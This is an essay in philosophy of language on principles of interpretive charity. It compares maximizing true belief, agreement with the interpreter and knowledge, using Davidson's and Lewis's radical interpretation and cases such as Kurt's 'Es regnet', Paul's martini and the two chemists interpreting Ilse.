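# Interpretive charity: maximizing truth, agreement or knowledge

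## What a principle of charity does

A principle of charity is a rule for interpreting people. An interpreter who follows one and is unsure what someone believes or means prefers interpretations on which that person does well by some standard, such as truth, agreement with the interpreter, or knowledge. Neil Wilson coined the phrase in 1959 for a rule about what names refer to. W. V. Quine borrowed it a year later for the translation of unknown languages, and in the 1970s Donald Davidson and David Lewis built it into general theories of thought and language. Philosophers in this tradition mostly accept that interpretation needs some rule of this kind. They disagree about the standard, and interpreters who use different standards can reach different conclusions about what the same person thinks.

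Interpreters need a rule because no amount of observed behaviour is enough to settle what someone believes and wants. Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, a doctoral thesis on theories of interpretation, describes someone who is disposed to check the BBC Sport website. The natural explanation is that she wants the football scores and believes that the site reports them reliably. But she could instead want anteaters to belch and believe that loading the page will make them do it. Either pairing makes it sensible to check the site. We could work out her beliefs if we knew her desires, or the reverse, but we can't work out either from her behaviour alone.

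Speech adds another unknown, meaning. Which sentences a person accepts as true depends on both what the sentences mean and what she believes about the world. Davidson calls her acceptance of a sentence a "vector of two forces", a phrase that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* also uses. An interpreter who hears only which sentences a stranger accepts can't tell how much is due to belief and how much to meaning, just as someone who sees only where a boat ends up can't tell how much the wind moved it and how much the current did.

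### Kurt and Karl

Davidson named the problem "radical interpretation" in a 1973 article. His interpreter has no dictionary and no prior information about what the speaker thinks. Davidson proposed that she can still find out which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. She can often recognize the attitude of holding a sentence true without understanding the sentence, just as a visitor to a foreign parliament can tell that a member means what he is saying.

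In Siantonas's retelling the speaker is Kurt and the sentence is "Es regnet". The interpreter begins by treating utterances as sincere assertions and corrects herself as she goes: if the listeners laugh, Kurt may have been joking; if they bristle and he repeats himself angrily, he probably does hold the sentence true. Then she looks for sentences that he accepts in some circumstances and not in others. Kurt comes out with "Es regnet" only when it is raining. One cloudy day a man standing well back from a window, with condensation running down the glass, says "Es regnet", and Kurt, who is right beside the window, appears to challenge him. She now has good evidence for a regularity:

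(1) Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when, and only when, it is raining near him.

What she wants is a statement about meaning, or at least about the conditions under which the sentence is true:

(2) "Es regnet", as Kurt uses it, is true when, and only when, it is raining near him.

Statement (2) does not follow from (1). Suppose that "Es regnet" means that the weather is dry, and that Kurt has the weather backwards, so that he believes it is dry whenever rain is falling on his head. This is a mad hypothesis, but (1) would still hold. Charity lets the interpreter get from (1) to (2) by assuming that Kurt is mostly right about such things, an assumption that Davidson thought no interpreter could do without. She can then also make sense of the man at the back of the room, who means the same thing by "Es regnet" as Kurt does but has mistaken condensation for rain. Charity therefore leaves room for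 error, and it gives the interpreter a settled meaning that she can use to recognize one.

The mad hypothesis also shows why nobody can interpret one sentence at a time. To keep it, we would have to say that Kurt thinks umbrellas are for dry days, that he likes being wet, or that his word for "umbrella" means something else, and each of those changes would force others. We therefore have to compare complete candidate interpretations, each of which assigns contents to all of a subject's words and mental states. When philosophers argue about a single word, as they often do, they are comparing two complete candidates that they assume to be equal everywhere else.

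Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, puts the problem more abstractly. He asks us to imagine that we want to know a man named Karl as a person, given only the complete physical facts about him. These facts, which Lewis calls P, include how Karl moves, what light and sound he absorbs, the masses and charges of his particles, his whole physical history, and what would have happened to him had things gone differently. The task is to "solve for the rest", which consists of Karl's beliefs and desires as we would put them, the same beliefs and desires as he would put them, and the truth conditions of the sentences in his language. Until we understand that language, we have to ask separately whether Karl believes that snow is white and whether "ownsnay isyay itewhay", Lewis's Pig Latin example, expresses something he believes.

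According to Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Davidson's and Lewis's projects differ in the evidence available to the interpreter. Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour, while Lewis's also has facts about what is inside the head. Chalmers adds a variant for AI systems that starts from the computational facts. Even with the extra data, Lewis's interpreter needs a rule, because a complete list of particle positions doesn't include the fact that Karl believes that snow is white. Lewis therefore lists six constraints that connect the physical facts to the mental ones, and charity is one of them. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, calls his original statement of the problem "unduly individualistic", because it would be the right one only if Karl were a unique being.

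### Ranking the candidates

Behaviour and the other evidence rule out some candidate interpretations but leave many others, and a principle of charity ranks those that remain. Some notation makes it easier to compare the rankings that different principles give. Let *I* be a candidate interpretation, which attributes a set of beliefs to the subject, and let *J* be an interpreter.

- **T(*I*)** is the number of those beliefs that are true.
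- **A(*I*, *J*)** is the number of them that *J* shares.
- **K(*I*)** is the number of them that amount to knowledge on the subject's part.

According to truth maximization, the best interpretation is the one with the highest T. Agreement maximization uses A instead, and knowledge maximization, which Timothy Williamson proposed, uses K. Suppose that Kurt has held "Es regnet" true on twenty occasions and that it was raining on nineteen of them. He has nineteen true beliefs about the weather if the sentence means that it is raining, but only one if it means that the weather is dry. If the two interpretations are otherwise equal, truth maximization favors the first because its T is higher by eighteen.

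Nobody should take the counting too literally. As Chalmers points out, someone who believes *p* arguably also believes, dispositionally, *p or q* for every *q*, which makes the totals infinite. What matters is the difference between candidates, and this is usually clear enough when two candidates differ on a handful of beliefs. Candidates can also tie for the best score. In Quine's best-known example, a speaker says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit runs past. As Labinaz notes in *Rationality in Linguistic Interpretation*, the word could refer to rabbits, parts of rabbits or temporal stages of rabbits, among other things. Wherever there is a rabbit there are rabbit parts, so the speaker is right equally often on each reading, and T gives no basis for choosing between them. Both Davidson and Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy of this sort may remain after charity is applied.

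K(*I*) can never exceed T(*I*), since nobody knows a falsehood. A(*I*, *J*) can be higher or lower than T(*I*), depending on how much *J* knows and how often she is wrong, and it equals T(*I*) if *J* believes every truth and nothing else. Real interpreters fall short of this, and they have no access to the truth except through their own opinions. So an interpreter trying to maximize T will often do exactly what she would do if she were trying to maximize A. Lewis imagines someone complaining that charity by our own lights rests on mere opinion, and replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is a fair reply about how to interpret in practice, but it doesn't show that truth and agreement are the same standard.

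An interpretation gains a point on T, but not on K, for attributing a true belief that is not knowledge. Siantonas describes a person indoors who sees rain on what he takes to be a window and concludes that it is raining. It is raining, but the "window" is a screen that shows weather at random. He does not know that it is raining, because his belief is true only by luck: he could very easily have looked when the screen showed a blue sky. Someone out walking in the downpour, who sees and feels the rain, could hardly be wrong about it. Philosophers call the walker's belief safe, unlike that of the man at the screen, because similar beliefs formed in a similar way would not easily have been false. On Williamson's view, only safe beliefs are knowledge, although safety by itself is not enough.

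He can't tell from his experience that the screen is a screen, and his confidence may feel just like the walker's. K therefore depends on how the subject is connected to the world as well as on what is going on in his head. T also depends on the world, but only on whether his beliefs are true, however he came to hold them.

### Making it so, or finding it out

So far, charity might be a good way for interpreters to find out what people believe, while something else determines those beliefs. Or charity might itself determine them. On this constitutive reading, Kurt believes that it is raining *because* the best interpretation of him, by the standard of charity, includes that belief.

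Quine defends charity as a means of discovery. He thought that if a translation makes a whole tribe contradict itself, the translator has probably made a mistake, since that is more likely than the whole tribe being so foolish. This argument is about probability, so it allows for the unlikely case in which the tribe really is foolish. Colin McGinn deliberately allowed for exceptions too. He held that we must interpret people as trusting their own experience but, as Siantonas reports, he added that a being who systematically distrusted its experience would be possible, though uninterpretable, which someone who holds the constitutive reading can't accept.

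Lewis is the clearest case on the other side. He says outright that he is asking how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not how we could find out about Karl, and he uses an all-knowing interpreter to dramatize that question. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) explains the thinking behind this approach. Our concepts of belief and desire get their content from an everyday theory of how people work, and that theory portrays people as more or less sensible in what they think and do. So nothing counts as somebody's system of beliefs and desires unless it more or less fits the portrait. Elliott stresses that the theory credits people with a modicum of rationality and expects lapses. Davidson is harder to place. Labinaz takes him to treat charity as a constitutive norm, while Siantonas finds him asking both what makes words mean what they do and how we could know what they mean,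 with most of the effort going into the second question. Davidson's texts support Siantonas's reading, since he spends so many pages on what evidence an interpreter could have.

The choice between the readings matters most when the interpreter is ignorant or mistaken. Suppose that *J* has no window and relies on a faulty instrument that reads "dry" whenever it rains. She listens to Kurt through the wall. Each time he says "Es regnet" she believes that the day is dry, so the candidate with the highest A(*I*, *J*) is the mad one, on which his sentence means that the weather is dry. If charity is a method of discovery, she has made a mistake that a working instrument would correct. If charity is constitutive and the standard is T or K, she has still made a mistake, because what Kurt means depends on the rain and on him, not on her. But if charity is constitutive and the standard is agreement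 with *J* as she stands, she is right. Kurt does mean that it is dry until the instrument is repaired, and an interpreter next door who has a window is equally right that he means the opposite.

That can't be correct. Anyone who wants agreement to be constitutive has to idealize *J*. The obvious idealization is an interpreter who believes all the truths and no falsehoods, which makes A equivalent to T.

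In the reverse case, the interpreter knows more than the subject. Kurt is in a windowless room and has heard nothing about the weather, so he has no evidence that it is raining. *J* has excellent evidence, because she is outside watching the rain. Kurt picks up an umbrella on his way to the door. On one candidate interpretation, he believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry. On another, he has no opinion about whether it is raining and takes the umbrella every day as a precaution. Both interpretations fit what he does, but only the first gives him the belief that it is raining, which *J* holds and which is true.

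If charity is only a method, *J* can overrule a rule that gets Kurt wrong by using whatever else she knows about him. If charity is constitutive, the highest-scoring candidate is the truth about Kurt's mind, so she has nothing to overrule the rule with, and a rule that scores candidates badly is false. On either reading, a better-informed interpreter needs to know how T, A and K each rank the two candidates, and whether any of them can keep her from crediting Kurt with beliefs about things only she has seen.

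## Charity as maximizing true belief

Truth maximization is the oldest of the three rules, and it began as a rule about names. Neil Wilson, in "Substance Without Substrata" (1959), wanted to know how words connect with things. He approached the question by asking how an investigator could discover whom a particular person is talking about when he uses a particular name. The person in his example is Charles, who accepts five sentences about "Caesar", to this effect:

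1. Caesar conquered Gaul.
2. Caesar crossed the Rubicon.
3. Caesar died at the hands of assassins on the Ides of March.
4. Caesar couldn't stop using the ablative absolute, a construction in Latin grammar.
5. Caesar had Boudica as his wife.

The investigator understands all of Charles's other words but knows no Roman history. She takes the name "Caesar" out of each of his five sentences, which leaves five conditions that an individual might meet. She then goes through every individual in the universe and counts how many of the conditions each one meets. Julius Caesar meets the first four, Boudica's husband meets only the fifth, and nobody meets all five. Wilson tells her to choose the individual who makes the largest number of Charles's statements true, so "Caesar" refers to Julius Caesar. Charles therefore has one false belief about him, that he was married to Boudica, who lived a century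 later.

Wilson does not consider how Charles acquired these sentences. Suppose that Charles learned eight sentences about Caesar at school, half of them true and half false, and has since forgotten three of the false ones. His score is still four to one, the same as if he had read Roman history all his life and made one mistake.

Wilson could treat one name in isolation because he assumed that the investigator already understood the rest of the language. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, drops that assumption and applies the rule to all of a speaker's words at once. On his version, the words have whichever set of referents would maximize the truth of the speaker's "commitments". Her commitments are everything she would agree to if asked, even if she has never said it or thought about it, and whatever follows from those things.

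### Most true, fewest false, highest proportion

Philosophers often say that charity means making people right as far as possible. That could mean giving them the most true beliefs, the fewest false beliefs, or the highest proportion of true beliefs. The three aims coincide in Wilson's case, because Charles has five sentences whoever "Caesar" refers to. If every sentence is either true or false, each one that becomes true is one fewer that is false. Al-Khalfa, in *Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge*, notes that maximizing truths, minimizing falsehoods and maximizing the proportion of truths are then equivalent.

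The rules can favour different interpretations when the candidates differ in how many beliefs they attribute. This can easily happen, since people don't put most of their beliefs into words, and an interpreter can often explain the same behaviour with more beliefs or with fewer. Suppose that interpretation X gives the subject 90 true beliefs and 10 false ones, while Y gives her 60 true beliefs and no false ones. X is better if we want the most true beliefs, but Y is better if we want the fewest false ones or the highest proportion of true ones (100 percent to 90). The second and third rules can also conflict. If Z gives her 8 true beliefs and 2 false ones, it has fewer errors than X but a lower proportion of true beliefs (80 percent to 90).

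Each rule goes wrong if nothing else constrains it. An interpretation with 91 true beliefs and a thousand false ones beats X on the first rule. An interpretation that gives the subject no beliefs scores perfectly on the second, and one that gives her a single true belief scores perfectly on the third. So defenders of truth maximization (the first rule) usually add that other things must be equal. Williams, in *Mindreading Simulation and Interpretation*, states the rule this way, as a supplement to the requirements that an interpretation make sense of the subject's choices and of how she responds to her evidence.

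Having the *most* true beliefs is also different from having *mostly* true beliefs. Davidson argued that we couldn't understand someone who was wrong about most things. As Jackman points out, even if this is right, it only sets a minimum. X, Y and Z all give the subject mostly true beliefs, and Davidson's argument gives no reason to prefer whichever has the most. The interpretation with the most true beliefs may also fall below the minimum. Jackman imagines a speaker with fifteen beliefs about "Aristotle", seven of which are true of one man and at most six of which are true of anyone else. Under Wilson's rule, the name refers to the first man, even though eight of the fifteen beliefs are false of him.

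Anyone who prefers a minimum proportion of true beliefs has to decide where to apply it. In *Charity and Error-Theoretic Nominalism*, Båve asks whether charity could refute philosophers who think that there are no numbers and that most of our ordinary beliefs about them are therefore untrue. A minimum for our beliefs as a whole wouldn't refute these philosophers, because our true beliefs about tables and the weather could make up for the untrue ones about numbers. A separate minimum for every word would refute them, but it would also imply that the Vikings couldn't have been as wrong about Odin as they were.

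### Which facts count

Truth maximization scores beliefs against all the facts, including facts that neither the subject nor anyone else could have known. Suppose Charles also believes that Caesar sneezed on the morning he crossed the Rubicon, though no record or trace remains to show whether he did. If Caesar did sneeze, the interpretation on which Charles means Julius Caesar gains a point. In a closer contest than the one with Boudica's husband, that point could be decisive, and on the constitutive reading an undiscoverable sneeze would then determine whom Charles was talking about.

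This is odd, but I don't think it refutes the rule.

Historians have long disputed which river the Rubicon was, yet Charles refers to a river when he uses the word, so what a word refers to can depend on facts we cannot establish. The more serious difficulty is that the rule counts any match between what someone accepts and how things are, even a coincidental one. The facts it counts may therefore have no connection with that person.

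### The man with the martini

Richard Grandy built a counterexample around such a coincidence in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini, and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man is not a philosopher. A philosopher is also drinking a martini out in the garden, but Paul can't see him and doesn't know he is there.

Paul's sentence is true if "the man with a martini" refers to the man in the garden and false if it refers to the man in front of Paul. Truth maximization therefore favors the man in the garden, and so do the other two rules, because only one sentence is being interpreted. But Paul is obviously talking about the man he is looking at, whom he has mistaken for a philosopher.

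Grandy's principle of humanity, on which we interpret people by asking what we would think in their position, gives the right answer. In Paul's place we could easily be wrong about the profession of someone in front of us, but we would have no beliefs about a stranger in the garden. Grandy explains this with a causal theory of belief, on which Paul can't have beliefs about the man in the garden because the man has had no effect on him.

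Separating Paul's words from what he has in mind might save truth maximization as a rule about words, but it doesn't save it as a rule about belief. Philosophers distinguish what an expression refers to from what a speaker uses it to draw attention to, and perhaps Paul's words, taken strictly, fit the man in the garden just as well. But Paul's belief is about the man in front of him, and that belief is false.

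### Counting over the whole of a person's thought

A better reply is that Grandy has applied the rule to one sentence when it should apply to everything Paul believes. Paul also believes that the man with the martini is in front of him, visible to him and standing indoors. These beliefs are true of the man in view and false of the man in the garden. The garden interpretation makes one belief true but at least three others false, so an interpreter who maximizes truth would reject it.

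Jackman defends charity in this way against a series of similar cases. In one, a pedestrian feels drops of water from an air conditioner and says that it is raining. We could make his statement true by letting "rain" cover condensation from air conditioners. But he is also committed to the claim that rain doesn't come from air conditioners, and when he sees the machine dripping he says, "That's not rain." The new meaning would make his passing remark true but falsify claims that he holds much more firmly.

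Firmness matters because Jackman weighs commitments by how entrenched they are instead of counting them. Counting would lead to the same infinite totals that Chalmers points out. One commitment is more entrenched than another if the speaker would keep the first and give up the second on learning that one of them was false. The best interpretation makes true the consistent set of commitments with the greatest total weight.

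Jackman needs the weights for harder cases than Paul's. Suppose that everything we believe about Thales, the early Greek philosopher, is false of him but happens to be true of a hermit who had no causal connection with us or with anyone we have heard from. If we simply counted true beliefs, "Thales" would refer to the hermit. Jackman replies that we are also committed, mostly without noticing it, to views about how memory, perception and testimony work. We assume that a memory of meeting Peter comes from having met Peter, and we would not accept that a name we learned from other people could refer to someone none of them had any connection with. These views support so many of our other beliefs that we would give up almost everything we think about Thales before abandoning them.

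Weighting can also handle Timothy Williamson's story of Emanuel, a longer version of the martini case. Emanuel looks at one woman and imagines a detailed life for her that happens to fit another woman he has never heard of. These details may outnumber his beliefs that fit the woman he sees, but he would presumably give them up before giving up the belief that she is standing in front of him.

Al-Khalfa argues that considering the whole of a person's thought is not enough. In a case adapted from Saul Kripke, a man meets Jones at the market. The next day he sees Smith raking leaves in the distance, mistakes him for Jones, and thinks, "Jones is raking leaves." The name "Jones" still refers to Jones. But combining "Jones" and "this guy" (the man with the rake) with each of "is Jones", "is this guy", "is raking leaves" and "was at the market" gives eight sentences that he accepts. If "Jones" refers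 to Jones, four of them are true. If it refers to Smith, six are. Every further detail he notices about Smith widens the gap in favor of Smith, because he accepts it both of "Jones" and of "this guy". Al-Khalfa works through the case with a rule that counts known sentences, and observes that the same problem arises for true belief.

Counting distinct beliefs instead of sentences, so that two ways of saying the same thing count only once, would not always determine what a word refers to. Two complete interpretations might attribute exactly the same beliefs to the man and differ only over what "Jones" refers to. Both would then give him the same number of true beliefs, and nothing else in his thought would favor one over the other.

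Jackman's weights seem to give the right answer here too. If the man learned that he had been watching Smith, he would take back "Jones is raking leaves" and keep "Jones was at the market", because he came to accept the first by looking at Smith and the second by meeting Jones. The weights work because they reflect where his beliefs came from, which Wilson left out. Truth maximization gets these cases right once it includes that information, but the interpretation then depends less on truth than on where the beliefs came from.

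Applying the rule to everything at once also creates a problem that the single-name version didn't have, because Wilson's investigator already knew what "conquered Gaul" meant. Båve observes that if we have to interpret all the words together, we could make every sentence true by taking each one to mean that 1 = 1. He adds that requiring the interpretation to be simple and easy to learn wouldn't exclude this. We need another constraint, such as requiring that the subject's beliefs make sense of what she does. This is a good reason to treat truth maximization as one constraint among several, as Williams's "all else equal" does, but the others then have to be strong enough to eliminate absurd interpretations before we count truths.

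Even with those constraints in place, the reply from holism works only when a bad interpretation causes a problem elsewhere. The garden interpretation failed because it made Paul wrong about where the man was standing. Suppose that we now interpret Paul correctly, as having a false belief about the man in front of him, but also credit him with the belief that there is a philosopher in the garden. The extra belief is true and contradicts nothing else he thinks, and we can suppose that it makes no difference to anything he does at the party. Paul has no idea who is in the garden, but the addition raises his total of true beliefs by one, and nothing in the rest of his thought counts against it. Williamson has a more extreme example, in which an interpreter credits Stone Age people with truths of quantum mechanics, and in *Philosophical "Intuitions" and Scepticism about Judgement* he rejects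 truth maximization in favor of a rule that counts knowledge.

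## Charity as agreement with the interpreter

Wilson's rule tests Charles's beliefs about Caesar against the facts. An interpreter in the field has only her own beliefs about the facts, and Davidson usually stated charity in terms of those beliefs. His wording changed over twenty years, and he eventually stopped telling interpreters to maximize agreement.

### Davidson's wording, 1973 to 1991

In his 1973 article "Radical Interpretation", Davidson told the interpreter to choose truth conditions that "make native speakers right when plausibly possible", judged by her own view of what is right. He also said that she wants a theory that "maximizes agreement", which he explained as making the speaker right, as far as we can tell, as often as possible. At this stage Davidson treats being right and agreeing with us as the same thing. Bennett quotes both passages in *Davidson Review* and objects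 to the reasons Davidson gives for them.

He immediately added that we can't take "maximizes" literally. A language has infinitely many sentences, so the number of shared beliefs and the number of true beliefs are both infinite.

A year later, Davidson (1974) wrote in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that we make the most sense of other people when we interpret them in a way that "optimizes agreement". An interpreter who optimizes can accept one disagreement to avoid a less plausible one. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, and sailors tell them apart by where the smaller mast stands. Your friend may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, in which case you disagree about the boat. Or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch, in which case you differ only over the word. Davidson finds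 the second explanation more plausible if your friend has good eyesight and a clear view. Because each explanation involves one disagreement, an interpreter has to consider which mistake a person in your friend's position would be likely to make.

By 1983 Davidson had given up counting beliefs. In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (reprinted in Davidson (2001), *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*), he says that there is "no useful way to count beliefs" and so no clear meaning to the claim that most of a person's beliefs are true. The interpreter now reads some of her own standards of truth into what the speaker accepts. She most needs to find him right in the beliefs he holds most stubbornly and those most central to the rest of his thought. This is close to Jackman's idea of weighing commitments by how entrenched they are, except that Davidson's interpreter weighs them by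 her own judgment.

In the introduction to a 1984 collection of his essays, Davidson wrote that interpretation aims at understanding, not agreement, though he still thought that understanding requires the right sort of agreement. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas point out in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that understanding and agreement can conflict, because sometimes we can interpret a speaker as rational only by attributing to her false beliefs, or beliefs very different from ours. Suppose a man spends all afternoon digging for treasure in a garden where we know there is none. If we assume he shares our belief that there is no treasure, we can't explain why he is digging.

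In "Three Varieties of Knowledge" (1991), Davidson divides charity into two principles, which makes conflicts like this easier to describe. Under the principle of coherence, the interpreter looks for a degree of logical consistency in the speaker's thought. Under the principle of correspondence, she takes the speaker to be responding to the same features of the world that she would respond to in similar circumstances. A few lines later, he instead describes correspondence as crediting the speaker with a degree of what the interpreter takes to be true belief.

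These two descriptions sometimes conflict. Someone in Kurt's windowless room would not be responding to the rain, but the interpreter outside believes it is raining. Davidson doesn't say which description should prevail.

### Why the interpreter must find agreement

In 1973 Davidson argued that agreement is more than a convenient starting assumption, because if we can't interpret a creature as having beliefs that are largely consistent and true by our own standards, we have no reason to think that it has beliefs or is saying anything. We could write a dictionary that translated the notes of a wind chime into remarks about the weather. If nearly all of the remarks were false, we would conclude that the chime wasn't talking rather than that it was badly informed.

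Bennett agrees that we should begin by assuming that the speaker is right, because we should generally attribute an error only if we can explain it, and we can't explain it until we know something about the speaker's mind. But he sees this as the simplest of many ways to start, and he rejects Davidson's stronger claim that widespread error makes no sense. He asks what is unintelligible about a creature most of whose beliefs are false, even on simple matters, through a combination of bad luck in perception and weak intellect. He does think Davidson may be right that too much *unreason* would prevent us from understanding someone, but only because that claim is about reason and not truth.

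The wind chime example supports Bennett here, because a wind chime has no behaviour that beliefs would help to explain. If a creature with defective eyes acted sensibly on what it seemed to see, we would have plenty of reason to credit it with beliefs, however many were false. Davidson's argument therefore supports his principle of coherence much better than it supports his principle of correspondence.

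His other argument is about what it takes to be wrong about a particular thing. If a child tells us that whales are fish, we think she is wrong about whales. If she adds that whales have eight legs and spin webs, we start to think she means spiders. Davidson generalizes from such cases in "Thought and Talk" (1975). He says that a belief's place in a pattern of other beliefs determines what it is about, and that nobody can have even a false belief about something without "endless true beliefs about the subject matter".

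In the same essay he asks how sure we can be that some of the ancients believed that the earth was flat. The earth is one of a group of large bodies that circle a hot star, and he wonders whether someone who believed none of this could have been thinking about the earth at all.

But these people had no evidence that the earth circles the sun, and none that it is round unless they had noticed something like its curved shadow on the moon during an eclipse. Anyone standing on a plain with only their eyes to go by would naturally think the ground continued flat in every direction. We should expect them to make this mistake, so it gives us no reason to doubt that their beliefs were about the earth.

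Davidson's doubt also does not follow from his own argument. The ancients had many true beliefs about the earth: it was under their feet, crops grew in it, and dropped things fell towards it. His remark also illustrates a danger in seeking agreement. If we decide that the ancients' word for the earth stood only for the land they knew, "The earth is flat" comes out roughly true. We then agree with them only because we have changed what the sentence is about, and we overlook a mistake they really made.

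### Where agreement and truth separate

An interpreter can aim at truth only by relying on her own beliefs, so maximizing truth and maximizing agreement look the same to her. An onlooker may be able to tell them apart, because he may know where she is wrong or has no opinion.

Suppose Kurt is holding some coins in his closed hand and says he has "drei" of them. The interpreter can't decide whether "drei" means three or four, and she doesn't know how many coins he is holding. Neither interpretation gives him a belief that she shares, so maximizing agreement gives her no basis for choosing. But if he has three coins, maximizing truth favours "three", whether or not anyone has looked.

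The interpreter can ask Kurt to open his hand, but she can't always learn what a speaker knows so easily. If he is an expert on mosses and she isn't, he has many true beliefs about mosses on which she has no view, and none of them count in his favor under A. If she tried to maximize the *proportion* of his beliefs that she shares, his expertise would count against him, giving her a reason to interpret him as knowing less than he does.

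If an interpreter is wrong about something, a speaker who agrees with her is wrong too. Bennett points out that an interpreter whose own beliefs were mostly false could understand a speaker's mostly false beliefs by sharing them. Davidson accepted that people often understand each other on the basis of shared mistakes, but he denied that this could be the general rule. He argued that an omniscient interpreter, for whom agreement and truth coincide, would also have to find the speaker mostly right. Bennett finds it more plausible that such an interpreter could understand someone who was mostly wrong.

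### Two chemists and one speaker

A disagreement from the history of chemistry shows how much an interpretation can depend on the interpreter. Many eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things released into the air. Chemists now hold that phlogiston does not exist and that burning things combine with oxygen from the air. Joseph Priestley knew the oxygen theory well and defended phlogiston until his death in 1804, so we can imagine a phlogiston chemist who understands both theories and rejects the one we accept.

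Suppose that he and a modern chemist each visit the same speaker, Ilse. They understand all of her language except the verb "blenn" and the noun "velt", which she uses in four sentences that she accepts:

1. Burning charcoal blenns velt.
2. A metal blenns velt when strong heat turns it to powder.
3. A mouse blenns velt as it breathes.
4. A candle in a sealed jar goes out once it can no longer blenn velt.

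The phlogiston chemist thinks all four sentences are true if "blenn velt" means *give off phlogiston*, and he explains the fourth by saying that the air in the jar can hold only so much phlogiston. The modern chemist thinks they are all true if it means *take in oxygen*, and she explains the fourth by saying that too little oxygen remains in the jar.

| Meaning of "blenn velt" | Beliefs the phlogiston chemist shares | Beliefs the modern chemist shares | True beliefs |
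|---|---|---|---|
| give off phlogiston | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| take in oxygen | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If the two interpretations are otherwise equal, the two chemists will choose different ones when they maximize agreement, even though they have the same evidence about Ilse and both apply the rule correctly. Under truth maximization, the modern chemist is right and the phlogiston chemist is wrong, although he can't discover this by studying Ilse.

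Consistency could help him if she said more. Metals get heavier when heat turns them to powder in this way. Suppose Ilse weighs one before and after, and tells him the powder is heavier *because* the metal has blenned velt. On his interpretation, she thinks the metal became heavier by giving something off. He could attribute to her the belief that phlogiston has negative weight, as a few of its defenders suggested, but it would be simpler to conclude that "blenn" means *take in*. By following the principle of coherence, he would then attribute to her a theory he thinks is false. If Ilse has never weighed anything, he has no such reason to change his interpretation.

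Davidson was untroubled by some differences between interpretations, which he compared to the difference between Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales that record the same facts with different numbers. This comparison doesn't fit the two chemists, because converting a correct temperature to another scale never makes it incorrect, whereas Ilse is right four times on one chemist's interpretation and wrong four times on the other's.

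### Whose beliefs count?

The two chemists raise the same problem for the constitutive reading as Kurt's two interpreters, one of whom had a window and the other a faulty instrument. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson wants us to think of beliefs as "constructs" of our theories of interpretation and action. But each chemist has a different theory of Ilse, and she can't have both sets of beliefs just because two people have interpreted her.

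We might look to the community instead of the individual interpreter. In *Realism and Anti-Realism in Davidson's Philosophy of Language, II*, Stoutland takes Davidson's interpreters to rely on a notion of truth that is, roughly, the range of sentences our linguistic community holds true. This would stop one person with a faulty instrument from determining what Kurt means, but it does not protect against a mistake that everyone makes. In 1770 most chemists who had a theory of burning believed in phlogiston, and by 1800 most had abandoned it. If the community's beliefs determine what Ilse thinks, at some point between those dates she stopped believing that charcoal gives off phlogiston and began to believe that it takes in oxygen. Her belief could have changed without her learning anything or changing a word of what she said, only because chemists in Paris had persuaded other chemists.

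Stoutland concludes that Davidson's charity is incompatible with realism about meaning, the view that what makes our sentences true or false doesn't depend on our ability to find it out. Davidson didn't want to give up objective truth. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* he insists that the familiar objects around us make our opinions true or false, and in 1983 he says that the truth of an utterance depends only on what the words mean and how the world is arranged. But if agreement with an interpreter helps determine what the words mean, the interpreter's mistakes can affect whether the speaker's utterance is true. So Davidson needed something other than the interpreter's opinions to connect a speaker's beliefs with the world.

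### McGinn's objection and the appeal to causes

In "Charity, Interpretation, and Belief" (1977), Colin McGinn argued that we can attribute beliefs about a thing to someone without taking most of them to be true. He distinguished what a belief is about from how the believer thinks of it. Seeing a thing, for instance, can enable people to have beliefs about it even if they get nearly everything about it wrong.

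A community might believe that the stars are small lamps hanging a few miles up, lit by spirits every evening. They would be wrong about the stars' size, their distance and why they shine, but they could still point at the stars, name them and steer by them at sea. They would clearly have beliefs about the stars, and we could say so without first showing that most of those beliefs are true.

Bennett makes a related criticism of Davidson's claim about endless true beliefs. He can make sense of the claim only if it assumes that we think about a particular thing only through a description, such as "the thing that is G and H and J". On that assumption, someone whose descriptions fitted nothing wouldn't be thinking about anything. Bennett says that if Davidson's claim depends on this view, that is a reason to reject it.

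Davidson could reply that the stargazers also have many true beliefs about the stars, such as that they come out at night and that some are brighter than others. This is correct, but it helps him little. Almost anyone who has encountered a thing has endless simple true beliefs about it, and since Davidson concedes that we can't usefully count beliefs, he can't show that the true ones outnumber the false.

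Davidson has a better reply in his 1983 essay, where he says that in the plainest and most basic cases we must "take the objects of a belief to be the causes of that belief". When a star appears and a stargazer says "There's one", we take her to be talking about the star, because the appearance of stars regularly leads her to say this. Davidson can therefore agree with McGinn that our contact with things helps to determine what our beliefs are about. But if "There's one" is about whatever regularly prompts people to say it, they can't usually be wrong when they say it. The stargazers can make mistakes about lamps and spirits because they are right about something simpler, which is when and where a star is visible.

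Davidson contrasts this with the theories of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, which hold that a name can refer to a thing because of causal connections that speakers know nothing about. He thinks those theories leave more room for systematic error than his does.

Davidson still has to say *which* cause a belief is about, since light reaching the stargazer's eyes leads her to say "There's one" just as regularly as the star does. His answer again involves the interpreter. She and the stargazer both respond to something, and each notices the other's response. Davidson compares this to triangulation, because the two lines of response, traced outwards, meet at the star rather than at anyone's eyes. The interpreter has to contribute a second point of view and a sense of which things and which responses are alike, but not a theory of the stars.

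This account also removes any reason to doubt that the ancients had beliefs about the earth, since they stood on it, dug it and looked at it. Ilse's case is less straightforward. Both chemists can see what prompts her to say "The candle has gone out", and both will interpret that sentence the same way, but neither can see a velt. Davidson applies his rule about causes directly only to the plainest cases. For words further from observation, he tells the interpreter to preserve truth as far as she can. In practice this means truth as she sees it, so the two chemists will still interpret Ilse's talk of velts differently.

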